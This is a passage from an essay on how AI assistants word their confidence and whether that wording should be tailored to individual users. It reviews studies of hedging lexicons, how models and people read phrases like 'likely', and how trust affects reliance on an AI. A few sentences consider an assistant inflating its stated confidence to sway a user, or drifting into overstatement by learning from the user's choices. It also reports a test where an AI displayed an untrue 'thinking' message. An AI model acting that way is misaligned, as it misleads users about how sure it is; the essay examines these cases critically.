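| IPCC | above 66% | above 90% |
| ICD 203 | 55–80% | 80–95% |
| UK Defence Intelligence | 55–70% | 75–85% |
| American public, peak-value | 45–65% | 65–100% |
| American public, membership-function | 40–75% | 75–100% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". The British ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who estimates a 72% chance has no phrase for it.

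Ho and colleagues compared the IPCC's lexicon with their own using answers from British and Australian participants, who had read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated what the phrases meant. Although the participants could see the IPCC's table, only 27% of the British participants' best estimates fell within the official ranges. The lexicons built from Americans' interpretations did better across the two samples, with 40% of best estimates falling within the ranges of the peak-value version and 43% within those of the membership-function version.

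A lexicon based on how readers interpret the terms is a clear improvement on the IPCC's, but more than half of the estimates still fell outside its ranges. Some of the improvement also comes from using wider ranges, which are easier to hit but tell the reader less. "Very likely" covers 25 percentage points in the membership-function lexicon and only ten in the IPCC's.

The advantage over ICD 203, the American lexicon, is less clear. Ho and colleagues tested it on 27 British intelligence analysts, alongside two lexicons built from the answers of 34 Canadian analysts. Leaving out the most extreme phrases, 81% of the British analysts' readings fell within the American ranges, compared with 78% and 79% for the other two lexicons. The American lexicon did badly only at the ends of the scale. No analyst's reading of "remote chance" fell within its range of 1–5%, and only 12% of readings of "almost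 certain" fell within 95–99%. The Canadians had rated phrases only against multiples of ten. If the British analysts did the same, as seems likely, almost none of their answers could have fallen within such narrow ranges.

Narrow ranges at the ends have a purpose, too. Under the membership-function lexicon, an assistant would say "very likely" whether a drug had a 76% or a 99% chance of being safe for someone. Anyone deciding whether to take the drug needs to know which it is. Asking more people wouldn't solve this, because average readings of extreme phrases tend to be too close to the middle. Wintle and colleagues suggest that some words may have to be reserved for the most extreme probabilities. An institution would then have to define those words, and readers would have to learn the definitions.

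### The unread table

People can't learn official definitions without looking them up, and in two studies they rarely did. Wintle and colleagues showed participants eight statements from American intelligence reports and asked what phrases such as "likely" meant in them. One group had a clearly marked link to the ICD 203 table. Only 47% of that group opened it, and those who did opened it for an average of two statements out of eight. Across the whole group, that is roughly one statement in eight, the same rate that Budescu and colleagues had found in an earlier study with IPCC sentences.

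Having the link helped a little, but printing the range beside each phrase worked much better. Wintle and colleagues scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the participant's range and the official one by the total span the two ranges cover. If Ben takes "likely" to mean 70–90% and the official range is 55–80%, the two share 10 points out of 35, so his overlap score is 29%. The average score was 32% for people with no table, 39% for people with the link, and 44% for those who had opened it at least once.

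These participants had a stronger reason to look than most users of an assistant, because their whole task was to work out what the phrases meant. Someone who only wants to know if a museum is open is unlikely to consult a glossary.

Among the groups that could see the official ranges in some form, people who were better with numbers matched those ranges more closely, with a correlation of 0.25. Giving everyone the same words and table therefore doesn't ensure that everyone understands them equally well.

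### Putting a lexicon into a model

An assistant can apply a lexicon without its users seeing it. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* does this by training models on a fixed table of hedges. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the training raised the match between wording and confidence from 0.52 to 0.78, on the scale where 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Asking the untrained model to express its uncertainty produced a match of only 0.58. Training lowered the share of correct answers by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the set of questions.

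The score measures how well the model follows the table, not how well people understand the model, because the test used the same table to judge how sure a sentence sounds. The table is also weak at its extremes, where it labels any claim with confidence above 90% "certain" and any claim at 10% or below "impossible". A user who is told that a 92% claim is certain has good reason to feel misled if it turns out to be false.

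A short table also can't cover everything an assistant might write, such as "if memory serves" or "my best guess is". In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of whole sentences instead. They had four language models answer 200 questions at five levels of confidence, picked 10,000 sentences from the answers, and paid people online to rate how confident each sentence sounded, with five ratings per sentence. They then trained a small language model, which they call a mapper, to predict a sentence's average rating.

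The mapper's typical error was about seven points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 13.5 for GPT-5 when asked directly for a rating. The mapper also runs on a local machine at almost no cost, so a developer could use it to check how confident a draft answer sounds before the assistant sends it.

But the mapper predicts an average reader's rating, and Tao and colleagues removed much of the disagreement before computing the average. They kept a rating only if it lay within one standard deviation of the mean that careful raters had given for that level of confidence. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. About 34,000 would have remained if all the raters had been like the careful ones and their answers had followed a bell curve. Many of the removed ratings were surely careless, since some people gave 100 to sentences that declined to answer. But the filter can't separate careless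 ratings from honest but unusual ones, so it could remove some ratings from a reader like Ana or Ben.

Tao and colleagues concede that using the average reading of a hedge is "suboptimal", because people's readings differ widely. In their example, 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". They suggest predicting the whole spread of readings for a sentence instead. An assistant that uses one wording for everyone could then avoid the sentences that people read most differently.

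They also used the mapper to test how well models word their confidence without special training. They measured the chance that a right answer sounds more confident than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On a set of hard factual questions, telling the model to hedge when unsure raised this from 0.62 to 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 0.50 to 0.53 for GPT-5 (both 2025 models). An instruction that makes one model's wording a useful guide to its accuracy may therefore barely help with another model.

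### Training against a simulated listener

A developer can also train the model on the effect its words have, without using a lexicon. In LACIE (2024), a second language model plays the listener and decides whether to accept each answer. The training favours wording that gets right answers accepted and wrong ones rejected. Band and colleagues similarly used a simulated reader that year. It makes forecasts after reading a text, and the training rewards the writing model more when those forecasts are better.

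Unlike a table of phrases, a simulated listener can respond to the whole answer. This matters because a long, detailed explanation can sound confident even when it contains the word "possibly". But if one listener stands in for all users, the result is still population-level wording, and it will mislead Ana and Ben as much as a table would.

The approach also depends on the simulated listener interpreting phrases as people do. If the listener is a language model that treats "likely" as 80%, and most people read it as 70%, the assistant will learn to say "likely" when it is 80% confident, and most people will underestimate its confidence.

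### Where models and people disagree

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared models' readings of 17 phrases with those of 123 people. GPT-3.5's readings differed significantly from people's for 11 phrases and GPT-4's for 12. Ballon gives the count as 13 in *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an account of the study's published version from the researchers' own university. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points away from people's. According to Ballon, people took the word to mean about a two-thirds chance, and GPT-4 often took it to mean close to four-fifths. GPT-4 and people had the same median for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

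The language of the prompt also mattered. When Tang and colleagues prompted GPT-4 in Chinese rather than English, its median for "highly likely" moved by 10 points and its median for "we doubt" by 40. A simulated listener that works well in one language may therefore need a separate check in another.

A newer comparison that includes models more recent than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 finds a similar tendency. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 phrases expresses. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. As a group, the models put the phrases in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most other phrases a higher probability. The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about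 51% and people at about 37%.

Suppose a model uses "unlikely" to mean a 25% chance and a patient takes it to mean 20%. If the model calls a drug's side effects "unlikely", the patient will think the drug is safer than the model's estimate implies, and if it calls recovery "unlikely", the patient will be too pessimistic. Petridis and colleagues found weak evidence that the gap is larger for negative phrases such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, by about two points on average.

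This example assumes that a model chooses words by the same scale it uses to read them. Petridis and colleagues tested this by giving each model a number, asking for a phrase that matched it, and then asking in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Four of the small models had average errors above 25 points, the error they would have had by answering 50% every time. So how the stronger models read a phrase is a fair guide to how they use it, at least when they are given the number. Turning an internal confidence into words is a different task, and models can fail at it for other reasons.

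In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions, such as the estimated risk of a flood, and had them choose one of seven phrases for each, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for the same prediction, and its choices were off by an average of eight points from the midpoints of published ranges for those phrases, including the IPCC's. Most of the others were off by 24 to 41 points. Stating the probability in the prompt made no model more accurate, so the difficulty was in choosing the words, not working out the number. Most of these models were small, with four to eight billion parameters, and their results are weak evidence about leading assistants.

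Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models tended to overstate how likely an event was, but the upward shift that Petridis and colleagues found should make models understate it. The standard used to judge the models may explain part of this conflict. The IPCC reserves "very likely" for chances above 90%, so a model that uses it for an 85% chance is overstating by the IPCC's definition, yet many ordinary readers would understand it correctly. GPT-5.4's close match to published ranges therefore doesn't guarantee that the public will understand it. When Ho and colleagues tested the IPCC's ranges on British readers, most of their interpretations fell outside those ranges.

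*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* reports a much larger mismatch, with "very likely" valued at 36% for GPT-4o and 85% for people. The researchers chose the GPT-4o values that best predicted whether its answers to science questions were right, so the 36% reflects how reliable the model was when it used the phrase, not how the model interprets it. The figure also rests on few questions, and the value for "likely" came out at zero. Still, the study shows why a lexicon built from human readings can't be relied on to interpret a model that hasn't been trained to use it. On one set of maths problems, GPT-4o's wrong answers sounded slightly more confident than its right ones when the researchers scored its phrases by human readings.

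### Learning what the assistant means

Wording that a reader misunderstands at first might still serve that reader well later, if the assistant uses it consistently. Ana has probably learned that one friend says "definitely" when he means "probably". If the assistant always says "likely" when it is 70% sure, she could learn that too, and her error would disappear without any tailoring.

Schuster and Degen (2020) found that people adjust to a speaker in this way. Their participants watched either a cautious or a confident speaker describe the chance of getting a gumball of a certain colour from a machine. When the chance was about 60%, the cautious speaker said "might" and the confident speaker said "probably". After a short exposure, participants changed what they expected their speaker to say and how they interpreted the speaker's words. Those who had heard the cautious speaker took the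 same words to mean higher probabilities than those who had heard the confident one.

Those participants could see the gumballs, so they could compare each word with the actual chance. Ana never sees the assistant's credence. She can only find out later whether the museum was open, and a single outcome says little about whether "likely" means 60% or 70%. If she checks n answers that the assistant called "likely", the share that prove right will typically differ from the true rate p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). To tell 70% from 60% with reasonable confidence, she needs this error to be no more than five points, which gives

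n = 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² = 84.

So Ana would have to check about 84 "likely" answers, and more if the assistant is better calibrated on some subjects than on others. A frequent user may see that many in a few months. But few people check every answer, and the answers they do check may not be typical.

The experiment by Wintle and colleagues suggests that people don't easily adopt official definitions of confidence phrases as their own. After reading intelligence statements, participants said what the phrases meant to them personally. Those who had just seen the official ranges printed beside "likely" and three other phrases gave much the same answers as those who had seen no ranges. The group shown the ranges may still have learned what the phrases meant in the statements, since people can understand a usage without sharing it. If so, people would need to remember a separate usage for each institution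 or assistant they deal with.

The assistant also has to use its phrases consistently, or users can't learn what they mean. When Petridis and colleagues gave models the same number five times, GPT-5.4 nearly always chose the same phrase, but one small model used about three different phrases. A new version of an assistant could use the phrases differently from the old one, and users would have to learn them again.

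A rule that changes with the assistant's guesses about the user is even harder to learn. Suppose the assistant sometimes takes Ana for a novice and says "likely" when it is 60% confident, and sometimes takes her for an expert and says "likely" when it is 80% confident. If both happen equally often, about 70% of the "likely" answers she checks will be right. Even if she learns that figure perfectly, her estimate of the assistant's confidence will be ten points off every time. An assistant that learned once what Ana means by words like "likely" and kept to it would avoid this problem, because its rule for her would be as stable as a rule shared by all users.

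Ana can also misread the assistant's confidence if they both adapt at the same time. Suppose the assistant says "likely" for answers that are right 70% of the time, and Ana at first reads the word as 60%. Over several months, she learns to add ten points to the assistant's phrases. Meanwhile, the assistant has worked out from her early behaviour that she reads them ten points too low, so it switches to "very likely" for the same answers. She used to read "very likely" as 70%, but now she adds ten points and reads it as 80%. Because both corrected the same error, her estimate is now ten points too high instead of ten points too low.

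## How could an assistant fit its words to one person, and how much error would that remove?

To fit its wording to Ana, an assistant has to find out which phrase means 70% to her. Psychologists studied a version of this problem with human advisers long before chatbots. A financial adviser and a client can each use words like "likely" consistently and still misunderstand each other. The psychologists proposed translating between the two vocabularies without changing either, so that the client gets the phrase he would use for the probability the adviser has in mind.

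### Translating between two lexicons

Budescu and Karelitz (2003), in *Inter-personal Communication of Precise and Imprecise Subjective Probabilities*, describe how such a translator would work. Each person picks the phrases they normally use, usually between five and eleven, and rates how well each one fits 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The ratings give a membership function for every phrase. When the adviser uses a phrase v, the translator looks for the client's phrase w with the most similar function. One measure of the distance between them is the total difference over the whole scale,

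D(v, w) = ∫ |μ_v(p) − μ_w(p)| dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

A simpler measure is the distance between the two peaks. Ana's "very likely" and Ben's "fairly likely" both peak at 70%. If Ana forwards an answer to Ben, the translator would therefore change "very likely" to "fairly likely".

A 2005 experiment tested a method that needs much less information, just the order of each person's phrases. Twenty-nine students at the University of Maryland each chose seven phrases to fill seven evenly spaced slots on a scale from 0% to 100%. Together they chose 102 different phrases, 64 of which appeared in only one student's list. Even phrases that several students chose often had different positions, with "almost certain" anywhere from third to sixth.

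The students then used their own phrases to describe 100 spinners and 100 possible real-world events, such as scientists finding a cure for AIDS within five years. Phrases of equal rank had similar meanings, even when the words were different. The researchers measured how far apart two students' phrases were on a scale from 0, if both students used them for exactly the same probabilities, to 1, if there was no overlap. For the real-world events, phrases of equal rank were 0.34 to 0.50 apart on average, and phrases one rank apart were 0.54 to 0.72 apart. The match was closer for spinners, but the real-world events are more like what people ask an assistant about.

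Rank also predicted similarity slightly better than the membership functions did, with an average correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.54 to 0.59. A likely reason is that people use rating scales differently, which distorts the functions but not the rank.

The ranking is useful only because people chose their own phrases to cover the scale. Ana and Ben both rank "fairly likely", "likely" and "very likely" in that order, so having them rank a fixed list of those three would not show the 20-point difference between them. If they instead had seven slots to fill, with the fifth at 67%, Ana would probably put "very likely" there and Ben "fairly likely".

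### How well conversion worked

*You Say "Probable" and I Say "Likely"* (Karelitz and Budescu, 2004) reports three studies in which converting one person's phrases into another's significantly reduced communication errors. Budescu and Karelitz's earlier paper gives figures for four studies, with 128 students in total. The students judged the chance that a dart aimed at the centre of a partly shaded target would hit the shaded area, giving a number on some trials and a phrase from their own lexicon on others. The researchers then paired the students and counted how often both students in a pair gave the same answer for the same target.

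| Study | Same phrase, no conversion | Same phrase, after conversion | Same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 22–23% | 29% |
| 2 | 4% | 19–22% | 36% |
| 3 | 4% | 35% | 40% |
| 4 (across languages) | 6% | 34–35% | 40% |

The fourth study included native speakers of French, German, Spanish, Russian and Turkish. Its "no conversion" figure comes from the participants' own translations of their phrases into English, so the conversion method did much better than the speakers' translations.

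These agreement rates imply that two people's phrases still differed in 65% to 81% of comparisons after conversion. But exact agreement is a strict test. If one student says 70% and another says 75%, they count as disagreeing, which is why even numbers reached only 29% to 40%. The comparison with numbers also favors the converted phrases, because two students choosing from five to eleven phrases were more likely to match by chance than two choosing from 21 numbers.

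The 4–6% starting point overstates the original problem, at least for an assistant's purposes. Two people with few phrases in common will rarely choose the same one, but Ana can understand "a good chance" without ever saying it herself. The studies therefore show that conversion can find equivalent phrases, but not how much misreading it would prevent.

An assistant's task is slightly different because it starts from a number. Budescu and Karelitz propose choosing the phrase with the highest membership value at that number. They tested this rule on 118 students by checking whether it chose a phrase the student had used for targets they had given that number. It did so in 60% to 68% of cases, depending on the method of counting. The success rate was 40% or lower for about a quarter of the students and 75% or higher for nearly another quarter, so some users would be much easier to tailor for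 than others. The rule couldn't have matched every choice, because students used an average of 1.8 different phrases for targets they rated as equally probable.

For each phrase, the researchers also compared the peak of a student's function with the average number that student gave to the targets they had described with the phrase. The two typically differed by just under 10 points, which is half the gap between Ana and Ben, even though both came from the same person and every target was a shaded circle.

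Budescu and Karelitz had not yet tested whether translation improves decisions. Better understanding may change few decisions, since many misreadings don't affect what the user does.

### Learning one user's lexicon

The Maryland experiment took about an hour, and few people would spend that long describing spinners to improve their assistant's wording. Filling seven slots with phrases takes only a few minutes, and an assistant could offer this as an optional step during setup.

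The assistant could also learn gradually how a user reads its words. The clearest evidence comes when the user says how they read one. If Ana responds to "likely" by asking "so about 60%?", the assistant learns how she read the word that time. It could also occasionally ask her what chance she took a phrase to mean, but not so often that it annoys her.

Ana's own writing is less reliable evidence of how she reads a phrase. If she writes "I'm fairly sure, maybe 80%", this shows how she uses "fairly sure", and people are less consistent in choosing words than in reading them.

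Ana's actions are even harder to interpret. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that a model could adapt by continually taking in feedback from past actions. But if Ana looks up the museum's hours after reading "likely", she may have read the word as 60%, she may distrust the assistant, or she may look everything up because it takes only ten seconds.

The assistant also needs a starting point for users it knows nothing about, and the average readings provide one. The meta-analysis behind the table of hedges in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* gives averages for 35 common expressions. Ulmer and colleagues found in 2025 that lists of phrases with confidence values were scarce for English and practically non-existent for other languages. In those languages, an assistant would have to learn how each user reads such phrases with little data on how the average user does.

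*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method of choosing words that a developer could adapt for individual users. For each hedge, its lexicon stores a curve that shows how confident the hedge sounds, based on ratings by several language models. A model then receives some target hedges, their curves, and an instruction to rewrite an answer to match the hedges' level of confidence without changing its meaning. A developer could start every user with the same curves, then shift Ana's towards her own readings as the assistant learns about her, leaving the rest of the system unchanged.

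### How much error tailoring removes

A simple model gives an idea of what this effort could achieve. It uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of percentages because one person's difference from the average reader can't be 20 percentage points for every phrase. If the average reader takes "almost certain" to mean 95%, someone who reads it 20 points higher would have to take it to mean 115%. Log-odds have no upper limit, so the same difference can apply to every phrase. On this scale, 50% is 0, 60% is 0.41, 70% is 0.85, 80% is 1.39 and 90% is 2.20.

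The Maryland experiment provides another reason to use log-odds. On this scale, the probabilities for which a student used a phrase roughly followed a bell curve, with about the same spread for all seven phrases. The researchers tested for equal spread twice per student, and giving each phrase its own spread did not fit significantly better in any of the 58 tests. Equal spread simplifies the mathematics, although the result concerns how people use phrases, not how they read them.

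Suppose a user's reading of a phrase, in log-odds, is

x = m + b + e.

Here m is the average reading of the phrase, b is the user's personal shift, and e is noise that changes each time. Both b and e average zero. The shift has variance B across users, and the noise has variance E. The error is the difference between the actual reading x and the reading the assistant expected when it chose the phrase, and the expected squared error is the average of its square.

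With population-level wording, the assistant expects the average reading m, so its error is b + e. The expected squared error is

B + E.

With group-tailored wording, the assistant knows a label that explains a share R of the variance in personal shifts. The rest remains, so the expected squared error is

(1 − R)B + E.

With individually tailored wording, the assistant has seen n of the user's readings. For each one it calculates how far the reading was from the phrase's average, and then it takes the mean of these differences, a. This mean includes some noise, so the assistant should move only part of the way from the average reader towards a. The estimate of b with the smallest expected squared error is

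b̂ = a × nB / (nB + E).

The variance that remains in b after this estimate is BE/(nB + E). The next reading then brings new noise with variance E, so the expected squared error is

BE/(nB + E) + E.

Suppose B and E are both 0.36 and the label explains 5% of the variance in personal shifts (R = 0.05). These values are illustrative, not measured. The last column of the table shows where about two-thirds of readings would fall if the assistant is 70% sure and chooses its phrase accordingly.

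| Wording rule | Expected squared error | Most readings of a 70% answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population-level | 0.72 | 50–85% |
| Group-tailored | 0.702 | 50–84% |
| Individually tailored, after one reading | 0.54 | 53–83% |
| Individually tailored, after five readings | 0.42 | 55–82% |
| Individually tailored, shift known exactly | 0.36 | 56–81% |

The group label removes 2.5% of the squared error. A single reading from the user removes 25%, which is half of what perfect knowledge of the user would remove. Five readings remove about 42%. No amount of learning brings the error below 0.36, because the assistant can't predict the noise in the next reading. The last column is a better guide to what users would notice. Even perfect tailoring narrows the range of most readings only from 35 points to about 25.

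The assistant must also avoid overreacting to a user's first few readings. Suppose the average user reads "likely" as 70% and Ana's first recorded reading is 60%, which is 0.44 lower in log-odds. Under the formula, the assistant assumes half of that difference and expects her to read "likely" as about 65% next time. If it assumed the full difference, the noise in her first reading would affect its next choice of words. Its expected squared error would be E + E = 0.72, no better than if it had ignored her reading. After five readings the adjustment matters much less, because most of the noise has averaged out.

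Guesses from behaviour are less informative than stated readings. If a guess based on what Ana did after an answer has four times the noise variance of a stated reading, the assistant needs four such guesses to learn as much as it would from asking her once.

### When the assistant assumes the wrong shift

Suppose a user has no personal shift, so she reads every phrase as the average person does. With population-level wording, her expected squared error is just the noise, E. If the assistant wrongly assumes a shift of d, it expects m + d, but her reading is m + e. Its error is e − d, and because the noise averages zero, the expected squared error is

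E + d².

Suppose the assistant assumes she is an expert and expects her to read "likely" as 80%, when she reads it as 70%. The assumed shift in log-odds is 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54, which adds 0.29 to her expected squared error, raising it from 0.36 to 0.65. The added error grows with the square of the assumed shift, so assuming half that shift would add only about 0.07.

For a user whose shift is b, assuming a shift of d changes the expected squared error from b² + E to (b − d)² + E. This reduces the error only if her shift is in the same direction as d and more than half as large. Many members of a group don't meet that condition, even when the assistant knows the group's average exactly. In the example with R = 0.05, suppose the label divides users into two equal groups and shifts follow a bell curve within each. Tailoring by the label would then improve the wording for about 55% of users and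 worsen it for about 45%.

### What the model assumes

The illustrative variances are probably too large for a phrase like "likely". In the CAPphrase quiz, the standard deviation for "likely" was 10.3 points, which corresponds to a variance of roughly 0.27 in log-odds. A variance of 0.72 is close to the figure for "realistic possibility", the phrase on which participants agreed least. Choosing phrases that people agree on may therefore be an easier way to reduce misreading. An assistant that is 70% sure removes more error, for everyone, by saying "likely" instead of "realistic possibility" than perfect tailoring removes in the example. *Verbal uncertainty expressions*, a review of the research, similarly concludes that people agree on the meaning of some phrases and that a small, carefully chosen vocabulary can make communication precise.

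The proportional gain from tailoring depends on how much of the variance comes from personal shifts and how much from noise. The next table varies this split and keeps the total variance at 0.72.

| Wording rule | B = 0.54, E = 0.18 | B = 0.36, E = 0.36 | B = 0.18, E = 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-level | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Group-tailored (R = 0.05) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| After one reading | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
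| After five readings | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

When people read the same phrases repeatedly in experiments, their interpretations varied much more between people than within a person, which favours the left-hand column. In that case, a single reading would remove more than half of the error. But those experiments didn't change the topic between readings, say from museums to medicine, as might happen in an ordinary week with an assistant.

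The most important assumption is that Ana's shift is the same for every topic. It fails if she reads "likely" as a lower probability than other people do when the subject is museums, but a higher one when it is side effects. A topic that changes everyone's reading by the same amount is not a problem, because the assistant can adjust the average reading m for all users. Suppose half of the variance in personal shifts is shared across topics and half is specific to each topic. If the assistant has learned from five readings about museums, its expected squared error for a question about medicine is about 0.65, not 0.42, and more readings about museums could not bring it below 0.63.

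The Maryland experiment offers some support for a stable shift. The researchers compared how each student used a phrase for spinners and for real-world events, and found a significant difference in only 28 of 203 cases. But each student had about 14 events per phrase on average, too few to detect modest differences. The students also did everything in one session, so we can't tell from it whether they would use the phrases the same way a month later.

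Personal differences may also take another form. Budescu and Karelitz model differences in how people use numbers as a stretch or a squeeze in log-odds,

log-odds of the person's number = α × log-odds of the true chance + noise.

Someone with α below 1 gives numbers too close to 50%. Half of the participants had values between 0.55 and 0.98, about a third were almost exactly at 1, and the rest were above it. If people read words this way too, shifting all of a user's estimated readings in the same direction could make some of them less accurate. Suppose the average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" are 80% and 20%, and a user with α = 0.8 reads them as 75% and 25%. An assistant that learned about her from "likely" alone would assume she reads everything lower than average and expect 16% for "unlikely", which is further from her actual reading than the population average of 20%. To avoid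 this, the assistant needs her readings of phrases from both halves of the scale.

In the model, the assistant also always has a phrase that fits. If the available phrases are ten percentage points apart, rounding to the nearest one adds about 0.02 to the expected squared error for answers near 70%, roughly as much as the group label removes.

Finally, the model covers only how a user reads the assistant's words, and it assumes the assistant's credence is correct. If the assistant is 85% sure when it should be 70% sure, that mistake adds 0.79 in squared log-odds, more than all the misreading in the example. If an assistant is often overconfident by that much, better calibration would help users more than better knowledge of Ana.

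### Tailoring to expertise in practice

Developers already adapt answers to users' expertise, and two recent studies examined the effects. Both cover the level and style of explanations, not the words that express confidence.

*Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) examined 25,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The assistant answered at a proficient or expert level in 77% of them, and users of every level tended to have a better experience when it did. Users had a worse experience when the assistant answered below their own level, especially on complex tasks, and they wrote more when the levels matched. The study is observational, so other differences between the conversations could explain these patterns. For example, clearer questions may lead the assistant to answer at a higher level, and they are also easier to answer well.

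Siyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, tested an assistant for a business software platform. The tailored version gave novices detailed, step-by-step explanations with little jargon, and gave experts short answers with more technical terms. Participants answered eight questions from the platform's certification exams with the tailored version and eight with the ordinary one, with ten minutes for each set. The analysis covers 13 people and leaves out three experts who finished without using the assistant.

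| Participants | Score with ordinary assistant | Score with tailored assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 novices | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| 4 intermediates | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| 4 experts | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| All 13 | 58.1% | 62.0% |

The overall gain of about four points is less than one question out of eight, and with so few people it could easily be due to chance. Participants found the tailored assistant slightly more helpful, but also harder to understand and more frustrating. Siyan and colleagues suspect that the longer answers for novices were a burden under time pressure. When four of the novices later compared answers without time pressure, they preferred the tailored ones about 80% of the time.

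The experiment also shows how an assistant could misjudge expertise. In the company's earlier data, experts wrote longer questions with more jargon than intermediate users, which suggested that an assistant could recognise experts by their style. In the exam, novices wrote the longest questions and used the most jargon, because they often copied the exam's wording. An assistant that inferred expertise from style would have mistaken these novices for experts and given them terse, technical answers. Siyan and colleagues avoided this by relying on the role and experience that participants reported.

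Tailoring the style of an answer may change how confident it sounds, even if the hedge stays the same. A novice who reads "likely" in a three-paragraph answer may end up surer than an expert who reads it in a single line, though neither study measured this.

A direct test of tailored confidence wording would vary only the phrase, keep the answer, its length and the credence fixed, and ask users what probability they took the phrase to mean. Under the illustrative values above, with one reading from each participant in the test, it would need about 200 people per condition for the gain from tailoring to each person, based on one earlier reading, to be twice its standard error. Tailoring by group label would need about 25,000 people per condition to reach the same ratio.

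## Should stated confidence depend on how much the user trusts the assistant?

Unlike expertise or culture, trust doesn't necessarily affect how a user interprets the assistant's words. Suppose the assistant tells Ana there is a 70% chance the museum is open. She knows what 70% means, but the assistant has been wrong about museums before, so she puts the chance at 50% and stays home.

The assistant could get her to the museum by claiming to be 85% sure, but that would give her a false belief about its credence. Telling her "very likely" because she takes the phrase to mean 70% is different, since she then correctly understands how sure the assistant is. Her discount may also be justified. If only half of the museum answers the assistant is 70% sure of are right, 50% is the better estimate and the assistant is overconfident.

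### How distrust differs from misreading

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, use a formula for how people turn an AI's stated confidence c into their own estimate v of the chance that it is right:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = t + w × ln(c / (1 − c)).

Here t is the person's baseline trust and w is their sensitivity to differences in stated confidence. Someone with t = 0 and w = 1 takes every figure at face value. If Ana has t = −0.85 and w = 1, she reads a stated 70% as 50% and a stated 85% as about 70%.

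Users usually start with some trust in the assistant. At the beginning of Li and Steyvers's experiment, the average participant had a t of 0.60 and a w of 0.69, and so would read a stated 50% as about 65% and a stated 70% as about 77%.

Ana can end up with the same estimate whether she misreads a phrase or distrusts it. If she reads every phrase as 0.85 lower in log-odds than the assistant intends, she ends up at 50%, the same as if she understands the phrase but discounts it by 0.85. An assistant that learns only from her choices can't distinguish these cases, so it might start using stronger words for her when she is only sceptical. It would then overstate its confidence, even though nobody designed it to.

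The assistant could tell misreading from distrust by asking the user "What chance did you think I meant?" and "What chance would you give it yourself?" Suppose it meant 70%. If Ana answers 50% to both questions, she misread the phrase and needs a stronger one. If she answers 70% and then 50%, she understood it, and a stronger phrase would mislead her. Unlike a user's nationality or profession, trust can also change during a conversation, so the assistant would have to keep asking.

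### Changing the explanation instead of the confidence

Srinivasan and Thomason, in *Adjust for Trust*, tested ways for an AI to respond to a user's trust without changing its confidence score. Participants worked through 30 problems in a row. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, gave a final answer and learned which answer was correct. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople chose between two answers to school science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses based on a description of a patient. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control how often it was right and how well its confidence matched its accuracy.

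Trust was closely related to what doctors did when their first answer differed from the AI's. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These figures don't prove that trust caused the differences. For example, doctors who trusted the AI less may have been more confident in their own diagnoses.

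The researchers then had the AI respond to the latest trust rating. It added a few sentences supporting its answer when trust was below 5, and a counter-explanation (one or two reasons the answer might be wrong) when trust was above 8. The table compares these groups with participants who saw only the answer and score, at moments of low or high trust. The ranges span three settings: laypeople with a calibrated AI, laypeople with an overconfident AI, and doctors with a calibrated AI.

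| Addition | Reliance error it targeted | Over- and under-reliance combined | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation at low trust | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | Fell by 9–38% | Rose by 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation at high trust | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% | Fell by 19–36% | Rose by 8–20% |

Giving everyone an explanation every time worked less well. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that constant explanations exposed people to many misleading ones, since the AI also generated supporting explanations for its wrong answers.

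Making laypeople wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer reduced over-reliance and improved their decisions when trust was high. When trust was low, a ten-second message that "The AI is thinking..." made little difference. The message was also untrue, because the AI did no extra reasoning.

The explanations also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The model answered each science question ten times, gave the majority answer and used the size of the majority as its confidence. When the user's trust was low, it showed the reasoning from a run that reached the majority answer, and when trust was high, from a run that reached the other answer, if there was one. Under-reliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, over-reliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and accuracy at these moments rose from 58.4% to 67.8%.

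These results come from small groups of 30 laypeople or 20 doctors per condition. Most of the analysis pools decisions across people, so someone who distrusted the AI throughout counts more heavily in the low-trust results. When the researchers calculated a rate for each person first, the trends were similar, but most comparisons at low or high trust included fewer than ten people.

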